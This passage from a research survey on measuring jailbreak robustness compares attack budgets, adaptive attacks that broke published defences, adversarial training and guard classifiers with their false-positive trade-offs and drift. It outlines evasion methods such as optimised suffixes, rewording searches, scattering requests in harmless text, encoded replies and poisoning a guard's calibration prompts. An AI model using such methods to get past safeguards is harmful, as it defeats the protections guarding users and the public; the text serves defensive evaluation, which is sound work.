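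F(N) ≈ (1 − p_min)^N / P

With 400 requests, Qwen2.5 3B reached this point after about 100 attempts according to a lenient judge, but not within 10,000 according to a strict one. It reached this point sooner on smaller random subsets of the requests, which suggests that the change comes from the size of the test set rather than from a property of the model.

The log-normal has the best support so far, but the evidence is limited. Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model instead of changing the prompt's text. Larger models may show the same pattern. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates, and GPT-4o's curve seemed to improve faster than a power law. If that holds generally, power-law forecasts underestimate how often an attacker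 who keeps trying will succeed.

All these models also assume that p is never exactly zero, so every request eventually succeeds given enough attempts. No test can confirm this assumption, since even 10,000 failures in a row are compatible with any p up to about 0.0003, including zero.

### Equal attempts, unequal attacks

Counting attempts works well for comparing budgets within one attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests and found that attempt counts are a poor way to compare different attacks. A typical success rate counts a request as a success if any of up to K replies satisfies the judge, so the rate depends on K and the target's settings as well as on the attack and the judge.

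In Nguyen and colleagues' main comparison, an attack that puts the request into a fictional scenario got one reply per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewords the request could get up to 25. On Vicuna 7B, rewording succeeded more often, 64% to 32%. When they allowed both attacks at most five replies, rewording trailed by 50 percentage points. They had also cut the number of separate rewording searches from five to one, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal. Because they tested only 50 requests, they don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

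Extra attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a useless attack will appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 attempts, the same rate as the attack on model A. To test the effect of repetition alone, Nguyen and colleagues sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B 100 times. In the main comparison, none of these requests had succeeded without a jailbreak. After 100 tries, a search for refusal phrases counted all of them as successes, and a judge that also rated answer quality counted half. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so even half may be too high.

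Setting K to the same value for every attack doesn't make the comparison fair either. In this study, GCG and the fictional scenario each got one final reply per request. But the scenario was a ready-made template, while GCG first searched through 128,000 candidate suffixes (250 rounds of 512).

### Queries, computation, money and hours

A good measure of attack strength would be easy to record and mean the same thing for every attack, and a higher value would indicate a stronger attack. In principle, this last condition always holds, because an attacker with a bigger budget can leave part of it unused. In practice, attack success can still fall if the attacker uses the extra budget badly. For example, GCG can lower its loss further and get a response that opens agreeably but contains nothing useful.

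A count of every query to the target, like Lowd and Meek's count of test messages, includes the search as well as the final attempt. A provider can also see and limit this number. But it leaves out work done on a surrogate model, which can be most of the work in a transferred attack. Measuring computation covers the work on both models, but outsiders can't measure it on a closed model, and it leaves out human ingenuity, such as the idea of putting a request in the past tense.

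| Measure of strength | Easy to record? | Does more of it make the attack stronger? | Comparable between attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Yes | Yes, if the attempts differ | Poorly, because it leaves out the search |
| Queries to the target | Yes | Usually | Only if the attacks search on the target itself |
| Computation | On open models | Not always | Among automated attacks |
| Money | Yes, at current prices | Usually | Fairly well, until prices change |
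| Expert hours | Roughly | Usually | Fairly well, with equally skilled experts |

Queries, computation and paid labour can all be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol under the same test conditions. For the two unbroken models, the tests give only a lower limit on the cost of an attack, and that limit depends on how hard the testers tried. Dollar figures also need a date, because prices for the same work change.

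The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its team had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. All the systems would therefore score the same on the usual measure. However, finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said the time required had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

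The time needed to break a model also depends on the subject. Davies, who works at AISI, reported 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, presumably because developers protect most heavily against the worst outcomes. Open models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so Davies credits the improvement to work on safeguards rather than to greater intelligence.

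Expert time is also an imperfect measure. Testers who have broken one model bring those ideas to the next, which should make later models look weaker than they are. If the same team tested both models, this makes a 40-fold increase in expert time more impressive. The hours also include only the time spent finding a jailbreak. If someone publishes one that took seven hours to find, the next attacker can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

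The fifth prediction holds, and arguably matters more for chat models than it did for spam filters, because a chat model's replies vary. But jailbreak evaluations lack a shared horizontal axis for the curve. The number of changed words worked for spam because it reflected both the attacker's effort and the damage to the message, and no single measure reflects both for a jailbreak. A reasonable substitute would be two curves, one against the number of attempts for automated attacks and one against hours of work for human experts. Evaluators would also need to report the model's refusal rate on harmless requests alongside each curve.

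## Testing defences against attackers who know them

A security evaluation curve shows how well a system performs as one attack grows stronger. Another attack with the same budget may do far more damage, especially if its designer knows how the defence works. The sixth prediction is that a defence's success against attacks designed without it in mind is little evidence that it will stop adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat it. Malware researchers learned this in 2013 from a PDF detector that at first seemed almost impossible to evade.

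### A detector that copying couldn't fool

Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, classified PDFs by the objects they contain and how those objects are nested. Their best model, an SVM with a curved decision boundary, missed 44 of about 38,000 malicious files. They then attacked this model, assuming that the attacker knew it completely and could add content to a file but not remove any.

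A linear version was easy to evade by adding the feature with the most negative weight. This failed on the curved SVM, so Šrndić and Laskov tried the most aggressive attack they could think of. They copied all the features of the benign file that the detector passed most confidently into 5,000 malicious files. The detector missed 30 of them, up from 28 before the copying. (The paper gives the increase as 0.025%, though 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%.) The same attack cut a linear SVM's accuracy to about 50%. Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation, but concluded that the robustness must come from the SVM's nonlinear transformation of the features, which would be hard for an attacker to invert.

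A small example shows what was wrong with this. Suppose a detector looks for one suspicious element, a, and two innocent ones, b and c, and computes

g = 2a − 3b + 2bc

where each letter is 1 if the file contains that element and 0 if it doesn't. A malicious file with only a scores 2, and a legitimate file with b and c scores −1. Copying both innocent elements into the malicious file gives 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so the detector still flags it. Adding b alone gives −1, and the file passes. The gradient leads straight to this attack, because at the original file the score falls at a rate of 3 as b increases and doesn't change with c.

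Later that year, Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, published a gradient attack that evaded nonlinear SVMs. Šrndić and Laskov then used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

Biggio and Roli draw a narrow lesson from the case. When a system resists an attack that wasn't aimed at it, this gives no meaningful information about stronger attacks that are, so researchers should test different systems under the same worst-case assumptions. It doesn't follow that curved detectors are as weak as linear ones, and the plain gradient attack did need more changes to evade them. The mistake was to treat a lower limit as an estimate:

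share of inputs that the tested attacks get through ≤ share that some feasible change would get through

When the tested attacks fail, the left side is close to zero, but the right side could still be anything up to 100%.

### Hidden gradients

Gradient attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that evade the classifier.

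Suppose a detector's score is g(x) = 2 − x, where x is the amount of innocent content the attacker adds, and a file evades detection when its score is negative. Any x above 2 is then enough. If the owner rounds the score down to a whole number, every file keeps the same label, but the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An attacker can still train a smooth surrogate on the detector's labels and follow its gradient to, say, x = 3. This also evades the real detector, because rounding did not move the decision boundary.

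Once a defence masks the gradient, the gradient's length no longer measures vulnerability. Demontis and colleagues' formula for transferred attacks would predict no damage here because the target's gradient has length zero, but the formula assumes that the score is roughly linear near the input. Biggio and Roli note that attacks built on surrogates with smoother decision functions defeated distillation, which shrank gradients.

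*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences at a leading machine learning conference relied on gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts the causes of masking into three types. A defence can make the gradient wrong or nonexistent, as rounding does; make it random, by randomising the model or the input; or make it vanish or explode, by passing the input through a network many times. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks for each type, such as calculating the gradient with a smooth approximation of the step that blocks it, or averaging the gradient over many random draws.

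Gradient masking often produces detectable signs. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a strong warning sign when black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail. Researchers began to use five such signs as a checklist, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs don't cover every case of masking, so a defence can pass the checklist and still appear robust because its gradients are hidden.

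### Thirteen adaptive tests that were too weak

In response to the criticism, image researchers began testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Hardly any paper proposing a defence did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from top conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one well below the published figure, though not always to zero. The attacks required no new techniques. The designers' own tests had missed these weaknesses mostly because they reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence or gave the attack the wrong goal.

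One of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, masked gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image made the score jump. Its designers knew that a surrogate might get around the masking, so they trained a separate copy of the network and transferred attacks from it. These attacks had little effect, and they reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their best model. Tramèr and colleagues replied that transfer is a weak test because two networks with the same design can still differ a lot internally. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The failure of a surrogate attack therefore doesn't show that a defence works, even though such attacks can break some defences.

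Another defence looked for inputs on which the classifier was unusually confident, or whose label changed when noise was added. It caught both standard kinds of attack. Maximum-confidence attacks push an input as far past the decision boundary as possible, which made the classifier too confident, and minimum-distance attacks stop so close to the boundary that noise pushed the input back across it. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the attacked image until the network's scores for every class matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Once they also allowed for the noise, the defence detected none of their attacks, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%.

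The defence that came closest to withstanding attack had a separate detector for each class, and the detector for the class the classifier chose had to confirm the answer. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool whichever wrong-class detector was easiest to fool. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the chosen class, so the attack wasted part of its budget. Correcting the attack's goal lowered accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. GCG's goal, which is to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, has a similar flaw.

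Some errors were cruder. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk for AI safety researchers, Carlini describes a defence from a leading security conference whose accuracy rose from 92% to about 100% when its designers attacked it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Tramèr and colleagues doubt that a standard program could replace this manual work. AutoAttack, the best automated tool at the time, had been run on four of the thirteen defences and only partly succeeded against two of these, which they broke completely. They also point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

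### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, repeated the exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They argue that testing had got worse. Most researchers tested their defences against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or against a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence.

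Only two of the twelve defences they tested were meant mainly for jailbreaks. Most of the others target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page so that a model reading it acts against its user. The defences fall into four families:

- Prompting defences add instructions or repeat the user's request, so that the model is less easily distracted.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
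- Filters are separate guard classifiers.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check, such as asking the model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work. One method trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning. Another used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, scored the results, and kept the most promising. The attackers had plenty of computing power because the aim was to test whether a defence could be broken at all.

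The table shows results for prompt injection against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the medians leave out scenarios where it never succeeded.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks the untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 |
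| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Four filters | 0% to 28% | 71% to 94% | 21 to 46 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For MetaSecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96% under the search attack. In the jailbreak tests, attacks succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO, an optimised protective prompt, and on 100% against circuit breakers. Geisler and colleagues' improved attack had reached only 23% against a model with circuit breakers. The settings differ, but the comparison shows why even a much-improved attack gives only a lower limit on a defence's vulnerability.

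Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Participants succeeded without knowing which defence they faced, or whether there was one. They adapted to what they saw the model do.

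Some defences were left out because the attack would nearly always have failed against them. These defences make the model commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, so injected instructions come too late to change what it does. They work only for a limited range of tasks, and they offer little protection against jailbreaks, where the untrusted text is the user's own request.

The sixth prediction applies almost unchanged to language models, but it is harder to check there. For images, gradient descent finds attacks better than any person can, and Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence works. He doesn't think anyone can do this for a language model. When an automated attack fails on a chat model, the attack may just be too weak, so the best available check is to pay skilled people to try to break the defence.

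### A defence inside the model, broken and rebuilt

If refusal depends on directions in a model's activations, a defence could watch those directions for signs of tampering, as JBShield does. It computes one score for how toxic a prompt looks and another for how much it resembles a known kind of jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. The JBShield paper reports a 0% success rate for an adaptive version of GCG on Llama 3 8B.

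Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noticed that an attacker has to lower only one of the two scores. Their attack keeps GCG's search method but replaces the agreeing opening with a new objective:

minimise R(x′) + T(x′)²

R measures how strongly the activations point towards refusal, and T is the toxicity score. When the search lowered R alone, only 6.1% of the suffixes it produced got past both the model and the detector, because JBShield caught nearly all of them. The rate was 50% when it lowered T alone and 53.4% when it lowered both. These rates exclude requests for which the search produced no suffix. Out of all 100 requests, lowering T alone and lowering both each succeeded on 47, so nearly all the benefit came from targeting the detector. JBShield also has a second stage that adjusts the model's activations when it detects either concept. With this stage switched on,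 30.7% of the combined attack's suffixes still succeeded.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures alignment with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a fingerprint f of 15 numbers. It then computes how far f lies from the average fingerprint μ of harmless prompts:

d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

Σ describes how the 15 numbers normally vary together, so an odd combination counts as distant even if each number is ordinary by itself. RTV also computes a prompt's distance from plainly harmful prompts in the same way, and flags any prompt far from both groups. With a threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield.

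RTV's designers also attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps. This is a better test than most defences get from their designers, but the printed formula for the attack is a reason to be careful with the result. The term meant to pull a prompt towards the harmless group is λ/(d² + ε), where d is the prompt's distance from that group, λ sets the term's weight and ε is a tiny constant. Minimising this term makes d larger, which pushes the prompt away from the group. This could be a misprint, but the smallest λ they tried worked best, as one would expect if the term was hindering the attack.

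Their explanation for RTV's strength also seems doubtful. They argue that suppressing refusal conflicts with looking harmless, but models don't normally refuse harmless prompts, and Arditi and colleagues found a suffix that reduced alignment with refusal to about the level of harmless prompts. RTV also caught only 58% of PAIR's fluent prompts, and it was tested on only one model. Until other researchers have attacked it, the 7% is a lower limit like the others.

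### Training on attacks

The oldest way to prepare for adaptive attackers is to train on their attacks. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter around one simulated spammer, and Lowd and Meek retrained theirs on doctored spam. Adversarial training, in its strict form, builds the attacker into the training objective:

minimise over w the average of [ max over x′ in F(x) of ℓ(w; x′, y) ]

Here w stands for the model's weights, y is the correct label, ℓ is the loss, and F(x) is the feasible set around the input x. The inner part is an attack on the current model, and training repeats this attack as the weights change. A version that needs less compute collects attacks once and trains on that fixed list.

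Attackers can change their methods to get around a defence. Suppose a model answers a harmful request 60% of the time in one disguise and 50% of the time in another. Training on the first disguise alone might bring the 60% down to 5%. A tester who reran the old attack would measure that 5%, even though an attacker who searched again and found the second disguise would succeed 50% of the time. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov found that the defence proposed for PDFrate, an online malware detector, worked only against the exact attack its designers had anticipated.

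Nasr and colleagues say that for images, only adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks generated against it during training, has brought meaningful robustness, and only to the kind of changes used in training. Carlini reports that the best accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images barely improved in the four years after 2020. Adding another defence can undo part of the gain if the attack used in training doesn't work well against it. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence that hides random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same type of network with adversarial training alone kept more than 40%. The training attack probably didn't account for the randomness, so the network was never trained on the worst cases.

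The strict version is difficult to apply to language models. A jailbreaker may send any prompt, so there is no agreed F(x) to search. The search is also slow. GCG's standard settings test 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 for one suffix. Repeating this for 10,000 harmful requests would take 2.56 billion evaluations, and the attacks would be out of date as soon as the weights changed. The three training defences that Nasr and colleagues broke used examples generated with a mixture of simple rules and optimisation. The attacks that beat them didn't look like those examples, and many were written as if they were instructions from the system's operator.

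Larger models, or models that reason more, might generalise better from the attacks they have seen, but there is little evidence for this. General ability explained little of the variation in resistance that Davies reported. Participants in the competition attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning, which allows a rough comparison. In the five scenarios where neither version had an added defence, submissions succeeded more often against the reasoning version in three and less often in two. The success rate in one scenario was 10.7% with reasoning and 28.8% without it, while in another it was 12.8% with reasoning and 2.9% without it. Different people may have attacked the two versions, and these were prompt injections, so the figures don't show whether reasoning helps against jailbreaks, but they suggest that it isn't a dependable defence by itself.

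### Defences that slow attackers down

One objection to calling all these defences broken is that the standard is too high. Nasr and colleagues borrow it from cryptography, where a defence has to withstand an attacker with ample computing power, and they don't consider a defence secure if a few days of computing can break it. Most attackers are less persistent. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer gave up on messages that needed too many added words, and a defence that makes most attackers give up prevents harm even if an expert can beat it.

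The data partly support this reply. The strongest filter in the table, PIGuard, raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, and in 29% of cases the search found no successful attack in 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters usefully block unsophisticated attacks. But if a query costs five cents, the typical successful attack now costs $2.30 instead of $0.65, which would deter hardly anyone who wanted to steal data. With the filter, the agent also completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. RTV's thirteenfold increase in search steps would be more impressive if it holds up, though an attacker who finds a fluent jailbreak that RTV misses avoids the extra work.

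How much effort a safeguard must add to an attack depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Someone idly curious may stop after ten refusals, while someone trying to build a weapon may be willing to spend weeks. A developer who justifies a safeguard by the effort it adds still needs adaptive tests, because the easiest attack that works determines how much effort an attacker needs. A weak test will overstate both that effort and the safeguard's robustness.

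## Guard classifiers, false positives and drift

A guard classifier resembles a spam filter much more than a chat model's own refusal does, so the older results should apply most directly to guards. The seventh prediction is that a stricter threshold stops more attacks but also flags more legitimate inputs. A false positive from a spam filter can make someone miss an email, and one from a guard can leave a student's chemistry question unanswered.

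### Accepting only familiar inputs

Attackers can look for evasive inputs in regions with no training examples because, as Biggio and Roli explain, these regions can fall on either side of the decision boundary without raising the training loss. The enclosure defence closes them off by accepting only inputs close to known legitimate ones. In its simplest form, the rule is

accept x only if d(x, nearest known legitimate input) ≤ r

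Suppose a filter accepts only messages within a distance r of a known legitimate one. Of new legitimate messages, 99% lie within a distance of 3 and 95% within 2, and an attack lies at 2.5. With r = 3, the filter passes the attack and rejects 1% of legitimate messages. With r = 2, it stops the attack but rejects 5%. Reducing r increases false positives because legitimate users also send messages that nobody has sent before. The perplexity limit that Boreiko and colleagues put on prompts similarly accepts only text close to ordinary, mostly English text, which is why it rejected most requests in Finnish.

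Enclosure also fails when an attack's features match those of a legitimate input. Biggio and Roli point out that no learning algorithm can separate two such inputs, so the defender needs different features.

### The price of stopping every attack

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* for a single forbidden topic, helping someone build a bomb. They collected jailbreaks that human judges considered successful, lowered each guard's threshold until it caught all of them, and counted how many ordinary instructions the guard refused. They considered a guard broken if it refused more than 5% of them.

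The result depended heavily on the attack, and every guard failed against at least one kind. A guard built on GPT-4o could stop a hand-written attack while refusing only 0.24% of ordinary instructions, but it would have had to refuse all of them to stop an attack that planted text in the reply to mislead the guard. A guard fine-tuned from the open model Mistral 7B needed to refuse only 0.35% of ordinary instructions to stop PAIR, but 96% to stop the hand-written attack.

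Wang and colleagues' own guard, which works through a checklist before deciding, missed only one of 321 existing jailbreaks. It has no adjustable threshold, so only refusing everything would have stopped that attack, and they scored the guard at 100% refusals. This measure is harsh because one misjudged attack sets the score, but it is appropriate when the threat is a determined attacker, who needs only one working jailbreak and can reuse it.

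### Ten thousand flags for 95 attacks

Even a very low false positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. A guard that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate messages raises about 10,095 flags, of which 95 are real. If π is the share of messages that are attacks, the share of flags that are real is

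(0.95 × π) / (0.95 × π + 0.001 × (1 − π))

With π = 0.00001, about 0.9% of flags are real. Catching every attack would add only five real flags. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector by its false positive and false negative rates without considering how common attacks are. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of how researchers test malware detectors, traces the warning against it to network intrusion detection, where nearly all traffic is also harmless.

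How much this matters depends on what a flag does. If it only blocks a reply, one legitimate message in a thousand goes unanswered, which a provider might accept. If it sends the conversation to a human reviewer, about 99 reviews in 100 are wasted. In the latest system from Cunningham and colleagues, the first-stage probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic. At that rate, it would flag about 550,000 of the 10 million messages, but the system would refuse only 5,000 after the second stage checked them.

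### Constitutional Classifiers

That system grew out of an earlier one at Anthropic, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The earlier system's training data comes from a list of written rules, called a constitution, that says which content is allowed. For example, the rules allow explanations of the properties of household chemicals but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases these texts and wraps them in known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new training data.

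One classifier reads the prompt. A second reads the reply as the chat model produces it and estimates, at every token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. The system cuts off the reply at the first token t where

p(harmful | tokens 1 to t) ≥ threshold

Screening a reply token by token stops harmful text early but creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of triggering one, the guard would cut off about 0.5% of harmless 500-token replies. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single high score doesn't block a reply.

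Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

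A later version blocked more than 95% of a held-out set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and required 23.7% more computing. These much better figures come from an automated test of a guard with a different set of rules, limited to chemical weapons, so the 3,000 hours of attacks are not evidence for this version.

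Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to rules like the prototype's. The false positive rate was about 1.74%, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded than against the prototype. The comparison somewhat favors the newer version because people had aimed those attacks at the prototype, but both error rates fell. Better training data can therefore improve the trade-off between the two errors, which moving a threshold can't do.

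Further testing showed that attackers could evade detection by scattering a harmful request across harmless text, or by getting the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a guard that judges the reply together with the prompt, then reduced the computation it needed. The table compares their versions. In it, a serious flaw is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

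| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious flaws found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

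The fall in compute is large, and the probe itself adds almost none because it reuses activations that the chat model has already computed. The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one serious flaw, after 30 hours of work. At the previous system's rate, their 198,000 queries would have produced about 1.7 flaws, so the difference could easily be chance. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got either two-stage system to answer all eight questions in enough detail, but experts working outside the programme did find such attacks on the version without a probe. Zhu and colleagues reported in a 2026 study at Anthropic that automated search has since evaded deployed filters too.

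### Yesterday's training data

A guard classifier is trained on existing attacks but has to stop later ones. Gradual change in a classifier's inputs is called drift, and malware researchers found that their usual tests hid it.

Those tests split all the available files at random into training and test sets. Malware comes in families of related programs, so the training set contained relatives of almost everything in the test set, including families that appeared after the older files were written. Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malicious, and tested two detectors both ways. The table shows the detectors' F1 scores, which fall when a detector raises false alarms or misses malware.

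| Detector | Shuffled data | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Some earlier studies made a related mistake by taking their harmless apps and malware from different years. A detector can then score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by looking for phone functions that didn't exist when the malware was written.

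An unrealistically high share of malware can completely hide the decline. When 90% of the apps in both the training and test sets were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even on later data. A detector that flagged every app would score about 0.95 on such a test set, but only 0.18 if 10% of the apps were malicious.

Jailbreak detectors also drift. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) orders 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 by date. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining a detector every week on its own labels for the new messages, without further human labelling, cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

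Self-training worked because most new jailbreaks resembled recent ones. It can't fix a type of attack that the detector confidently labels harmless, since the wrong label goes back into the training data. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that separates a suspected jailbreak from its request, attaches it to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. The second detector missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some new kinds that the first had missed. Both tests probably understate the problem, because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and tested only single-message jailbreaks written by people.

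Shuffling also inflates detectors' test scores when the data has no dates. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to recognise malicious prompts. Its AUC was 0.996 on shuffled data but 0.912 on datasets not used in training. The chance that it ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one was therefore about 22 times as high on the new datasets as on the shuffled data.

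### Detectors at a realistic threshold

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues published a more practical test in *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026). They ran four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a chat model's internal signals on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 12 families of published attacks. They set a threshold and counted both false positives and missed jailbreaks, rather than measuring only how well a detector ranks prompts.

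A detector called MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and harmful prompts. When its thresholds were set to flag 5% of a tidy collection of harmless instructions, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but lowered MTK's average detection rate across the 12 families from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3.

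When false positives were limited to 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average for any model. MTK caught 17.4% on Llama 3, even though its average AUC there was 0.962. In the earlier example with 10 million messages a day, a guard that caught 41.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate would raise about 100,000 false alarms and catch about 42 of the 100 attacks.

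A detector can rank attacks well and still miss nearly all of them. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92 of 100 harmless prompts but lower than the other eight. The AUC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top five harmless prompts misses every attack. MTK came close to this on one family of suffix attacks. On Llama 3, its AUC was 0.918, but it caught 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% threshold. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of attacks from the same family when it wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it wrongly flagged 7.6%.

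Tehabsim and colleagues counted attack prompts whether or not they produced anything harmful, so a missed prompt isn't always a successful jailbreak. The attacks weren't in date order, and nobody had adapted them to the detectors. Anthropic trains its guards on far more data and sets their thresholds on real conversations, so these results are weak evidence of how well those guards work.

A threshold's false positive rate can also change when the developer updates the chat model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fixed a probe and a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a check on ranking alone would have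 missed the problem.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts corrected the drift in the false positive rate, as long as nobody had tampered with those prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target rate of 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores to the stored set therefore raises the threshold to about those scores. After such an attack, the guards flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

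The seventh prediction therefore holds for any given guard, and a strict threshold can produce many false positives. A developer can reduce the trade-off by building a better guard, but has to keep measuring both false positives and missed attacks on current traffic to know the threshold's actual error rates.

### The defender's advantages

Companies that run a chat model as a service have several advantages in dealing with these problems. These advantages don't extend to open models, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the guard.

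The clearest advantage of a guard classifier over a spam filter is that it can also check the model's reply. A spammer has to disguise only the email, whereas a jailbreaker also has to get a usable answer past the guard. On a sample of prompts from the red-team exercise, attacks on the chat model alone succeeded about 14% of the time. Adding a guard on the prompt cut this to 2%, and adding one on the reply as well cut it to 0.5%. Attackers can try to evade the reply guard by asking for an encoded answer, though this often makes the answer worse.

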